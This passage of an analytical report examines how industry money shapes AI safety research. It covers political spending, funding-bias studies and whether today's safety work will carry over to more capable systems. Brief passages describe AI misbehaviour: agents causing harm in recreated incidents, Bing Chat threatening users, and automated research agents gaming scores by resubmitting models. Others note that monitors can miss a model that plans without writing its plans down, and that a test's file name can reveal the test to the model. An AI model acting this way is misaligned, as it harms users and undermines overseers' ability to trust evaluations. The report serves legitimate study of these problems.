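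Accuracy matters especially here because experts disagree about the central claim. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole human species. A video could accurately describe a failed safety test and still exaggerate what it implies about extinction, so a fair assessment has to check both the facts about the test and the argument linking it to extinction.

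### Effects on opinion and law

The clearest test of the political money was a Democratic congressional primary in New York. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had written a state bill to regulate AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. The $21.3 million is about 21 times the cash OpenAI gave to all 14 of its policy projects.

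Bores lost in June, but his defeat does not show that the attacks worked, because money arrived on both sides and voters had other reasons to choose his opponent, Micah Lasher. The attacks may have drawn attention to Bores's main subject. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article, Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Losing candidates have reason to find something good in a defeat, but the networks' later behaviour fits his explanation. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending went to closely contested general-election races, though Leading the Future had $34 million available. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

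It is also hard to show that the money has changed any politician's mind. Leading the Future supports Andy Barr, a Republican Senate candidate in Kentucky, who favours a federal law that would block state AI rules. Reuters reported that it has also funded two candidates who oppose "heavy-handed" regulation. If the group chooses people who already agree with it, their later votes will seem to show its influence even if it persuaded nobody. The money could still affect the law by helping them win, but estimating how much would at least require comparing them with similar candidates who received no support.

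Opinion polls give little support to the claim that paid safety advocates created the public's distrust of AI. When Anthropic first gave money to Public First Action, it cited a poll in which 69 percent of Americans already thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. People who opposed local data centres mainly mentioned the environment and quality of life. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships. ControlAI's videos may have changed some viewers' minds, but most of the public's hostility seems to have other causes.

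The campaigns may also make it harder for governments to use good research. Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money from the opposing camps had polarised the field. In her view, policymakers now treat AI safety as something to support or resist, and pay too little attention to AI's effects on civil rights. If she is right, a legislator may reject a sound finding because it seems to come from the opposing camp.

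## How industry money changes which questions are studied

A legislator who rejects a finding because of who paid for it may be rejecting sound research. Knowing how industry money usually affects a field helps in judging how much the funder matters. The most useful measurements come from social media research, AI research in general, and medicine.

### Social media research

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examines 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. For each author, the researchers looked for funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, a job at one of these companies, or a joint paper with one of their employees. They counted a tie only if it fell within the three- to five-year period for which the journal requires authors to declare competing interests.

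By this measure, 49 percent of the papers had an author with a tie to industry. Only 20 percent of the papers disclosed such a tie, even counting those that listed a company employee as an author. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie that the journal's rules appeared to cover.

These figures could be too high or too low. Joint papers were the most common kind of tie, so a professor who had recently written a paper with a Google engineer would count as having a tie even if no money changed hands. But the researchers had to rely on public records, which miss most payments. When they checked those records against the CVs of academic editors, the records included only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

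Most authors had no tie to the companies, which repeatedly supported a small group. The top 10 percent of authors accounted for 79 percent of the total years of funding or collaboration, counted separately for each company. Almost every author with six or more papers in these journals had a tie.

Prominent researchers also edit and review other people's papers. An editor with a recent industry tie handled 35 percent of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of the published papers disclosed this. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only about one paper in five had no industry ties among its authors, editors and reviewers. That estimate is less certain because it relies partly on 82 reviewers who agreed to be named and may not be typical.

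The study also compared subjects by sorting the papers into five groups according to which earlier work they cited. If ties were unrelated to subject, about half of the papers in each group should have had one. This was the case for research on mental health, social networks and political behaviour. Ties were more common in research on how people share misinformation, which often tested users' reactions to false headlines. They were uncommon in research on platform dynamics, where a study is more likely to find a fault in the platform itself.

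This is what one would expect if companies preferred to fund research that blames users rather than products. There were nearly twice as many papers on sharing misinformation as on platform dynamics, although each received about half as many citations, so scientists' interest doesn't obviously explain the difference. But researchers also need a company's cooperation to test a warning label on a live platform, which they may not need to build a mathematical model of a network. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether the companies changed researchers' interests or chose people who already had them, and did not test whether papers with industry ties reached conclusions more favorable to companies than other papers on the same subject.

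### AI and language-technology papers

Companies fund a smaller share of AI research than their reputation might lead people to expect. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10 percent of the papers credited a company with funding, and about half credited only public or nonprofit funders. The share crediting a company rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. The true share is probably higher, since authors sometimes forget to mention a funder and may not mention free computing power.

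Papers with company funding had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for those with other funding and 10 for those with none. However, the correlation between funding type and citations was only 0.133. The study reports this as 13.3 percent of the variation in citations, but the usual method is to square the correlation, which gives less than 2 percent. Companies may also choose researchers who were already successful, or pay for tools that other researchers have to cite, such as PyTorch, Meta's widely used software library for machine learning.

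The evidence that company funding changes which subjects are studied is weaker. Company-funded papers made 77 percent of their citations to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75 percent for papers with other funding and 72 percent for papers with none. They cited more linguistics, while papers with public or nonprofit funding cited more theoretical work. All three groups cited their own kind of paper more than average. Company-funded papers did so only slightly, and less than the other two groups, although the study's title calls company-funded research insular on this basis. The data end in 2022, before OpenAI's Fast Grants and almost all other programmes for outside safety researchers.

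Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on language technology, the branch of AI that produced chatbots. They looked at who employed the authors, not who funded the research. About 28 percent of the papers had at least one author from a company, and in 2024 more than a third did. The share was 35 percent at EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences, but 18 percent at workshops.

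Bosten and Kleinberg call all of these papers conflicts of interest, because an employee has a reason to favour the company whether or not it affects the work. That definition is reasonable, but it counts the most visible ties, such as "Google" under an author's name. Readers cannot see that a university author had a Google grant last year or hopes to work there next year. The association that runs these conferences did not require authors to declare such interests, and Bosten and Kleinberg suggest adding a checkbox to the submission form. They did not measure whether company authors chose different subjects or reached different conclusions.

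Missing declarations also affect policy debates. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent article on AI regulation had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and the other four had co-founded companies that regulation might affect. The article argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before committing to strict policies. Readers deserved to know that some of its authors might benefit from a delay, even if the argument is right.

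### Medicine and tobacco

Medicine has the best measurements of whether a sponsor affects the results. The Cochrane systematic review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, though the reviewers rated that evidence as low quality.

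The reviewers had only four papers on harmful side effects, too few to show whether industry sponsorship affected what studies found about safety. The plausible range ran from far fewer favourable results with sponsorship to nearly three times as many. Findings about safety would be the more interesting comparison for this report.

The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks of quality, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. The reviewers concluded that the usual checks do not detect whatever causes the bias. For example, a company could conduct a well-run trial that compares its new drug with too small a dose of an old one.

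*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that this comparison was possible because most clinical trial reports name their funders and trials of similar drugs are alike enough to combine. The 75 papers in the Cochrane review covered more than 8,000 trials. AI safety has no comparable body of studies. One project may prove a theorem, another may build software, and a third may test whether a chatbot lies, so there is no common outcome, such as patient survival, on which to compare them.

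It is also harder to tell which result an AI developer would prefer. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to work, but Anthropic's study of agentic misalignment reflected badly on both Anthropic and its competitors. Much safety research is closer to laboratory science than to a clinical trial, and *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that less is known about how industry money affects basic research.

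The Cochrane review measures what researchers find once they have chosen a question, so it can't show how many questions went unstudied. Its figure of 1.27 is good evidence that a sponsor can affect results without obvious misconduct, but applying that number to AI safety would be a mistake.

Tobacco is a more common comparison but a less exact one. Casper and colleagues note that a cancer doctor told the US Congress in 1965 not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and they see the same reasoning in today's arguments against regulating AI. But a cigarette company had little use for accurate research on smoking and cancer because it had no safe cigarette to sell, whereas an AI developer that learns why its model gives deceptive answers can try to build one that gives fewer of them.

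Accurate research also helped the tobacco industry. In an earlier essay on technology research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how the industry promoted studies of the link between asbestos and lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, and the research was important, but it also drew attention away from cigarettes. A developer that paid only for research on criminals who misuse AI could have a similar effect, even if every study was excellent.

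### How funding can bias honest research

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) uses a disaster in heart medicine to show how industry money changes which questions are studied. Irregular heartbeats often come before heart attacks, so doctors hoped that drugs to suppress them would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea in 1979, warned that the drugs might also kill people. His group tested them by counting deaths, which took years, while Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle measured whether the drugs made heartbeats more regular, which took days or weeks.

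Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs that the companies' drugs had deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers whose methods suited the companies published more, wrote textbooks and advised the American drug regulator. Their quick test gradually became standard, even among researchers without company money. In 1989 a large randomised trial reported that the drugs increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

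Morganroth had used the same method before he took the companies' money, so there is no reason to think they corrupted him. Many industry-funded researchers helped run the trial that exposed the drugs' dangers. The companies had found honest people whose methods made the drugs look good, and helped them do more research.

Holman and Bruner tested this explanation with a computer model of 20 researchers who choose between giving a drug and giving no treatment. Giving no treatment succeeds 50 percent of the time and giving the drug 45 percent, but each researcher measures success slightly differently, and some of their methods make the drug look better. The researchers share their results without distorting them and update their beliefs by the rules of probability.

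A company then pays for extra experiments by anyone whose method makes the drug look good enough. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field. The chance of copying a particular researcher equals that researcher's share of the total output of everyone the newcomer could learn from. Productive researchers therefore influence the methods of future scientists as well as current beliefs. Even modest funding made the group much less likely to agree on the right answer. When everyone used the same method, the funding had no such effect, because the company could not favor one method over another.

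The same thing could happen in AI safety. Suppose 100 researchers each publish one paper a year on whether a safeguard works. Fifty use a method that finds serious faults 60 percent of the time, and 50 use one that finds them 20 percent of the time. The first group publishes 30 papers that report serious faults and the second publishes 10, so 40 percent of all the papers report them. If a developer's funding doubles the second group's output, that group publishes 100 papers, 20 of which report serious faults. The overall share then falls to 50 out of 150, or 33 percent, even though no researcher has changed a finding.

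The fall continues if newcomers learn each method in proportion to the number of papers that use it. The table shows a simplified case in which the field always has 100 researchers and each generation replaces the previous one all at once.

| | Papers using the 60% method | Papers using the 20% method | Papers that report faults | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the funding | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40% |
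| After the funding | 50 | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| Next generation | 33 | 133 | 47 | 28% |
| Generation after that | 20 | 160 | 44 | 24% |

The funding increases the number of reported faults from 40 to 50, so a developer could truthfully say it paid for research that found more faults. This helps an engineer who wants a list of faults to fix, but it leaves a regulator who asks how often safeguards fail worse off, because the literature now makes safeguards look more reliable than it did before.

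The example does not show which method is better. If the 60 percent method produces many false alarms, the funding may have made the literature more accurate. Holman and Bruner could call the result a bias because they had decided in advance that the drug was worse than no treatment. In AI safety, nobody knows the true answer in advance. But a developer that chooses methods for their reassuring results will get reassuring results whether or not they are true.

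Holman and Bruner found that more money from independent funders can make the problem worse. In their model, a public agency that funded the most productive researchers gave extra money to people whose output was high because a company had already paid for it. The researchers as a group did much better when the agency ignored company-funded work in judging applicants. The same problem could arise for a foundation or government institute that favours applicants with a strong record. A former company fellow with two papers will look better than an equally able researcher who had no money to write any.

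### Access, jobs, topic lists and publication terms

Companies can also steer research by controlling data. This can be more powerful than funding, because researchers can find money elsewhere but usually cannot get a company's records from anyone else. In one project described by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, researchers waited almost two years for data from Facebook. After several papers had appeared, they learned that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences Facebook had identified. There is no sign that Facebook did this deliberately, but outsiders could not check the data themselves.

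For a large study of the 2020 US election, Meta let academics choose their team from people who had taken part in an earlier project, but it had to approve every experimental design. The independent observer called this "independence by permission". The first published papers did not mention that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study. Even if the academics did everything right, they may have measured a version of the platform with less harmful content than usual.

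AI developers have even more control over some evidence. Outsiders can study a released model through the public service, but they may not know when the company has changed it or what other systems filter its answers. Studying an unreleased model requires the company's permission, so researchers who want access have a reason to avoid questions that would annoy the company.

The hope of a job in industry has a similar effect. One study cited by Gnewuch and Ruas found that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. A doctoral student who notices which subjects companies hire for may choose to study how to make a model follow instructions rather than whether companies keep their promises, even if both projects have public funding. Funding statements would not show this influence.

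A funder's list of topics also affects researchers who never receive a grant. A professor may spend a month adapting an idea to fit a developer's call, lose the competition, and do the project anyway because the plan is ready. OpenAI's Fast Grants drew 2,700 applicants for 50 awards, so the program may have changed the research plans of more rejected applicants than winners. Whether this was good depends on what the applicants would otherwise have studied.

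Publication terms can also affect which questions researchers choose. A developer with the right to redact a report can remove particular facts, and that right may also discourage researchers from starting projects whose main evidence they could not publish. A young researcher who needs papers to get a university job has good reason to study public models instead, so the company may never receive a paper it would want to block.

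### Where developers and the public want the same thing

Developers also have a good reason to fund research that finds faults. A bank will not buy an AI agent that occasionally deletes its records, and a hospital will not keep using one that invents test results. A developer that funds only flattering research will learn about faults from dissatisfied customers. A developer's interests in reliability are therefore close to the public's, and it should want outside researchers to use the methods most likely to find real faults.

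This argument is much stronger for AI than for tobacco, and it probably explains why developers have paid for so much work on hostile testing, monitoring and the inner workings of models. It also suggests that a selection effect need not favour reassuring results, because a company that wants to fix its product might choose the group that finds faults 60 percent of the time.

But a developer's interests match society's only while the developer would bear enough of the harm. Suppose a fault would cause $500 million of damage and cost $100 million to fix. Fixing it would save society $400 million overall. If the fault would cost the developer $200 million in lawsuits and lost customers, the developer would gain too. If it would cost the developer only $50 million and strangers would bear the rest, the repair would cost the company twice what it saved. These numbers are invented, but they show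 why a developer might be eager to study faults that lose customers' files and less interested in harm to other people.

The interests diverge further when the remedy is to delay a product, restrict its sale or accept a new law. Bak-Coleman and colleagues observe that companies may disclose a problem when they can afford to fix it, for example by recalling a faulty product. Asbestos companies noticed lung damage among their own workers, and Exxon's scientists accurately forecast global warming in the late 1970s. Neither the asbestos companies nor Exxon could fix the problem and preserve their profits, and they kept their findings from the public. An AI developer would be in much the same position if a study concluded that no current method can control a superhuman model.

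A company may also want to fix a fault without wanting to share what caused it. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong, according to Casper and colleagues. The company and the public both wanted a chatbot that did not threaten people, but Microsoft had little commercial reason to publish an explanation that other developers could have used.

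The shared-interest argument therefore supports company funding for work such as Apollo Research's monitors or the Princeton method for protecting a model during fine-tuning. It is a much weaker argument for relying on companies to fund research on whether they should slow down, who should pay for the damage they cause, or whether they obey their own safety rules.

### How to test these explanations

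If developers want to find reliability faults as much as the public does, company-funded and independent groups should find them equally often when they test the same models. Any difference between their results should appear mainly in research that could delay a product or lead to regulation. If companies favour methods that produce reassuring results, the groups they fund should also find fewer reliability faults. A third group would then have to repeat a sample of the tests, because the group that finds more faults could be making more mistakes.

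By the usual statistical standards, such a study would probably need only 20 to 25 papers from each group to detect a difference as large as the one between 60 and 20 percent in the example. Detecting a difference as small as the one in the Cochrane review, such as 50 against 64 percent, would take about 200 papers from each group. Detecting a fall from 40 to 33 percent in the whole field's share of fault-finding papers would take about 800 papers from before the funding and 800 from after. Comparing the two groups directly is therefore much easier than watching the field as a whole.

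Comparable groups would be hard to find, since the best researchers may attract the most company money. A pooled fund could solve this by taking, say, 60 projects that its reviewers had already approved, randomly assigning 30 to a company's money and terms and 30 to a public agency's, and then comparing what the researchers studied, found and published. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a cheaper method, comparing the same people's work before and after they join a company. If their topics change, the company has probably influenced them, but if they only publish more on the same topics, that would look more like Morganroth's case.

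The most useful evidence about which questions go unstudied would be the subjects of rejected proposals and unpublished projects. Medicine has public registries in which researchers record a trial before it begins, so others can notice if the results never appear. A similar registry for company-funded AI safety projects could leave out trade secrets and still show whether studies of certain subjects tended to go unpublished.

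*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) is closer to AI safety than the studies of social media or medicine. It compared corporate and academic papers from 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, which produces text, pictures or other material. Across all subjects, corporate papers had 119,845 citations, about one and a half times the 78,858 for academic papers. The companies' lead was even greater in research on safety and reliability. The study attributes part of the companies' influence, as measured by citations, to their different choice of subjects.

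According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), corporate research concentrates on work developers do before releasing a product, such as alignment and testing, and less on problems that appear when people use the product, such as bias. The two works may rest on the same data, so they should not count as separate confirmations. Both also describe research by companies themselves, and an outside researcher with a company grant might choose different questions.

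The pattern is not necessarily a distortion. People who think the greatest danger is a future system that nobody can control may be glad that companies concentrate on alignment, while people who worry about unfair decisions on loans and jobs will see the same figures as evidence of neglect. The figures don't show whether the companies' alignment papers are too optimistic.

Cost and habit could explain some of the pattern without any influence from companies. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers gave less weight to studies with human participants than social researchers did, and respondents overall named lack of time and money as the main obstacles to such studies. One interviewee said a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had to abandon a $300,000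 study of people working with AI after losing a major grant.

A university with no company money might therefore still test chatbots more often than it studies the people who use them. Some interviewees also worried that companies have a commercial reason to make their models look robust, but the survey did not measure whether company-funded results were more favourable. To find out, researchers would have to compare company-funded projects with others that have similar budgets and methods. Otherwise, they might mistake a preference that researchers already had for an effect of company funding.

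## Whether work funded now could help with AGI

Almost all the results so far come from models that were available at the time, and many of those were small. An AGI would be far more capable, and developers might build it differently. A safeguard that works on a small chatbot could fail on such a system, and a fault found today might be gone by the time AGI exists.

### Transfer to newer models

A finding should apply to a stronger model if that model shares whatever caused it. The Princeton group, for example, found that safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer. If developers train a future model in the same way and it also writes one token at a time, it may well have the same weakness, however capable it is. The limit is clearer for the mathematical result behind subliminal learning, which applies to models of any size but requires the teacher and student to start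 with the same parameters.

Safeguards are less likely than faults to carry over to a more capable model, which may find a way around them. A monitor might catch a model that writes out its plans but miss a successor that can plan without writing anything down. Tests are more likely to remain useful, because researchers can rerun them on each new model even if the old scores no longer apply.

Several recent studies have compared older and newer models. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gave the same 40 scenarios to older and newer models from nine product families. The newer model misbehaved less in five families and more in four. The clearest increases in misbehavior were 22.8 percentage points for xAI's Grok and 14.9 for OpenAI's GPT. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which tested agents based on 12 models, also found that some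 newer versions were safer, but the improvement varied between families.

Some faults in AI agents have persisted. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated reported incidents in which agents had caused harm and tested five current models on them. The models caused harm in 18 to 33 percent of these sessions, compared with 0 to 1 percent of matched control sessions. A sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, avoided harm in five recreated incidents where at least four of the other models had caused it. But Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 other incidents, and a setup error excluded 15 more. An empty reply does no harm, but it doesn't show what the model would have done without the filter. Testing one model cost between $0.54 and $47, so even a small outside group could repeat the tests after every release.

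Methods can fail to transfer even when they work very well at first. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a fellows' project on the weak-to-strong problem, which OpenAI's Superalignment team had promoted. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's answers. They measured how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance each method recovered. Two human researchers had reached 23 percent in seven days. The copies of Claude reached 97 percent. The same method recovered 94 percent on mathematics but 47 percent on computer code.

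Those results came from small open-weight models. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The company tested only one method and scored it in a simple way, so a different approach might have worked. But a developer would be unwise to rely on a safeguard that nobody has tested on a large model.

Existing tests can also miss new failures. After cybersecurity incidents that involved its models, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Studying the incidents therefore produced tests that Anthropic can use on its next model, even if that model also fails in other ways.

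### How far AI advances during a grant

The Alignment Project opened its call for proposals on 30 July 2025, and the UK government announced the project's first grants on 20 February 2026. A one-year project that began then will end about 19 months after the call opened. METR's "time horizon" gives a rough idea of how much AI systems might improve in that time. It is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts.

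If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in *m* months. Over 19 months, doubling every four months gives 2^(19/4), or about 27. *METR Time Horizons* reports METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months, which gives a factor of about 7. The table also covers the shortest and longest projects UK AISI recommended.

| Length of project | Time from call to end | Growth if the horizon doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every seven months |
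|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 13 months | 10 times | 4 times |
| 12 months | 19 months | 27 times | 7 times |
| 24 months | 31 months | 215 times | 22 times |

At the faster rate, if the best agents could do one-hour tasks when the call opened, the best agents at the end of a one-year project could do tasks of more than three working days. Administrative delays add to this growth. UK AISI promised in *How to apply* to make decisions by 19 November 2025. If it had met that date, a one-year project could have ended about three months earlier, when task length would have grown about 15 times instead of 27.

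These figures are much less exact than they look. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth over 19 months from about 11 times to about 21. The estimated time horizon rose by 55 percent for GPT-5 and fell by 57 percent for one version of GPT-4, although neither model had changed. The pace may also change. *METR Time Horizons* forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

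Task length also measures what a model can do, which is only part of what a safety researcher needs to know. A model with a horizon 27 times longer may still have the fault a project set out to study. But a new training method could make a study obsolete within a month, even if the horizon barely changed. Researchers can reduce this risk by switching to newer models during a project, which is easy with a benchmark but hard after six months spent examining one model's internals.

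Theoretical results may go out of date more slowly because a proof depends on its assumptions and not on any particular model. If an economist proves that two AI systems with no memory of each other cannot collude under certain rules, the theorem will still be true in ten years, but it may no longer be useful if developers have by then given all their systems permanent memories.

### The case for theory

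OpenAI called for "uncorrelated" outside work and wanted the Alignment Project to fund ideas that would still matter if today's methods stopped working.

Suppose that ten approaches to alignment each have a 10 percent chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. Now suppose that all ten need today's methods to keep working as models grow, which has a 20 percent chance, and that each approach then has an independent 50 percent chance. Each one still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only about 20 percent. Adding another approach of the same kind would barely raise that total, while adding an unrelated one with a 10 percent chance would raise it to 28 percent.

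So it can make sense to fund a theory that will probably fail. Resolution, the nonprofit that Coefficient Giving funds, believes safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. Resolution competes with those companies for researchers, so it has a reason to say this, but OpenAI's own argument for outside funding is similar.

Among other kinds of evidence, Resolution is looking for an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training procedure makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare given enough time and data. Researchers have proved such guarantees for some reinforcement learning algorithms, but not for neural networks, the kind of system behind today's language models. Resolution doesn't expect to prove one for neural networks. It plans to prove results under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions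 as possible.

In a method called debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge the answer. A mathematician might prove that honesty is the best strategy when both systems argue perfectly. But if ordinary training never produces systems that argue that well, the proof doesn't apply to the systems it does produce. Researchers would also need a theory of what training produces, which is why Resolution wants specialists in both subjects to work together.

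One objection is that theory of this kind may never affect how companies train their models. Resolution concedes that no theory-focused nonprofit has yet managed this at the scale of the most advanced systems, and it calls doing so within two or three years an immense challenge. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Resolution calls today's primary alignment technique, trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Researchers including Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution, established it at OpenAI and DeepMind, where they could try it on real systems.

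There may also be too little time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* quotes Irving, who was chief scientist at UK AISI when the Alignment Project opened, as saying that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development". It takes time for a theorist to find a result, for an engineer to test it, and for a developer to decide that it is worth adopting. If superintelligence arrives in the next few years, as Resolution thinks it may, even a correct theory could come too late.

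Theory can be useful without producing a complete solution. A proof that a popular kind of oversight must fail under realistic conditions could stop a developer from relying on it. Resolution stayed independent partly because it might find only obstacles, in which case, it wrote, "We might need to yell." Such a warning would help only if a company or government listened.

### Automated alignment researchers

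Both theory and experiments could progress faster if AI systems did much of the work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten known faults, including deception, flattery, jailbreaks and invented facts. Chen did the research as an Anthropic fellow, so the study is an example of company-funded outside work.

For each fault, four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, based on Claude Opus 4.8, then looked for a way to fix the fault in a small open-weight model. Each agent proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate evaluator scored the trained model, and all five agents could see the results before they tried again. They repeated this process for up to 48 hours. The agents were not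 allowed to use benchmark questions as training data or copy answers from a stronger model.

The score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result each method closed. A method that raised a model from 40 to 70 points out of 100 had closed half the gap. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. Closing 90 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 percent on another gives a score of 30 percent, compared with 50 percent for an ordinary average. A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall.

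Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. Their best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods reduced almost all the faults in longer conversations with Petri, an automated tool designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 human safety researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. They had an average of 2.5 years' experience and up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. At $4 an hour each, five agents would use about $128 of model time in that period. A researcher paid $150 an hour would cost up to $1,200 for one idea. Neither figure includes the cost of the processors or of building the system.

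In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave some agents a human idea to start from and let others choose their own. Both groups did about equally well. This suggests the agents needed little guidance on these problems, although people had already chosen the faults and the benchmarks.

The comparison with people was also uneven. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each fault. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points would make the top-scoring one look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

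Anthropic's summary makes the agents' advantage look larger than it was. It says the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20 percent, but the human figure is an average of six researchers' proposals. The summary also says the agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal, which must therefore have closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

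The summary also claims that the agents fixed the faults "without degrading capabilities". But in the longer account on Anthropic's research blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the models scored lower on a test of following instructions after each of the ten fixes, and in five cases the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The samples were so small that a method could usually pass the check unless the drop exceeded about 11 to 13 points. Some of these drops may be due to chance, but a customer would care if they were real. The paper's title is more cautious than the blog's, since it omits "Reliably" and limits the claim to "Well-characterized" failures.

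In an early test on a much more capable model, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model than Sonnet 5. In about 60 hours they closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released version. They used about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic called roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. But the normal procedure has to prepare a model for every kind of customer, while the agents worked on ten faults. The agents also improved their methods using Petri, the same tool that produced the final score. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

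### Work that outsiders would still do better

Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, ran the Petri audits and searched for cheating, which they found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from a flagged attempt. But if all Claude models tend to overlook the same kind of mistake, adding another Claude model as a checker won't help much.

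This problem is worse when there is no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses tasks on which human judgement is unreliable, such as deciding whether many separate experiments show that a new model is safe. Developers train AI agents partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that people do not notice. The agents may also make mistakes no person would make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested.

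Many studies by the same kind of agent can also create false confidence. Suppose five studies each have a 10 percent chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. If copies of one model wrote all five and share a blind spot, that chance could be as high as one in ten. Bowkis and colleagues point out that later experiments expose such errors in most fields, but a developer that wrongly concludes a very powerful system is safe may not get another chance.

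Outsiders are well placed to check this work because they can use different models and have less reason to want a favourable result. Chen and colleagues released their code, so a university group could rerun the experiments with another company's model as the judge and a larger test of instruction-following. Even a modest project like this could show whether the side effects are real. Anthropic concluded from the April study that evaluating ideas, rather than producing them, could become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

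People also still have to discover faults that nobody has measured. The agents needed a benchmark to optimise against, and they relied heavily on existing research. For flattery, 98 percent of their methods used one published technique. When the researchers removed the literature survey, the agents closed 20.7 percent of the gap on that fault, down from 29.4 percent, although each version was run only once. Cheap agents may therefore make a new idea or benchmark more valuable, because they can quickly try hundreds of variations on it.

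Outsiders will find this harder if they cannot use the best models. Resolution predicts that developers will keep some of their most advanced systems from general release for long periods and may share them only with groups that have strong security. A large nonprofit may be able to pay for such security, but two doctoral students probably can't. Automation could then speed up research inside companies much more than research that checks the companies' claims.

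### People and shared tools

Training people may be a better investment than any one experiment, because a researcher can go on to study each new generation of models. Resolution argues that judgement about which experiments to run or theorems to prove comes from long experience and intensive mentoring, and that the best people still have more of it than AI systems do. It also describes a shortage of experienced researchers who could help found new organisations.

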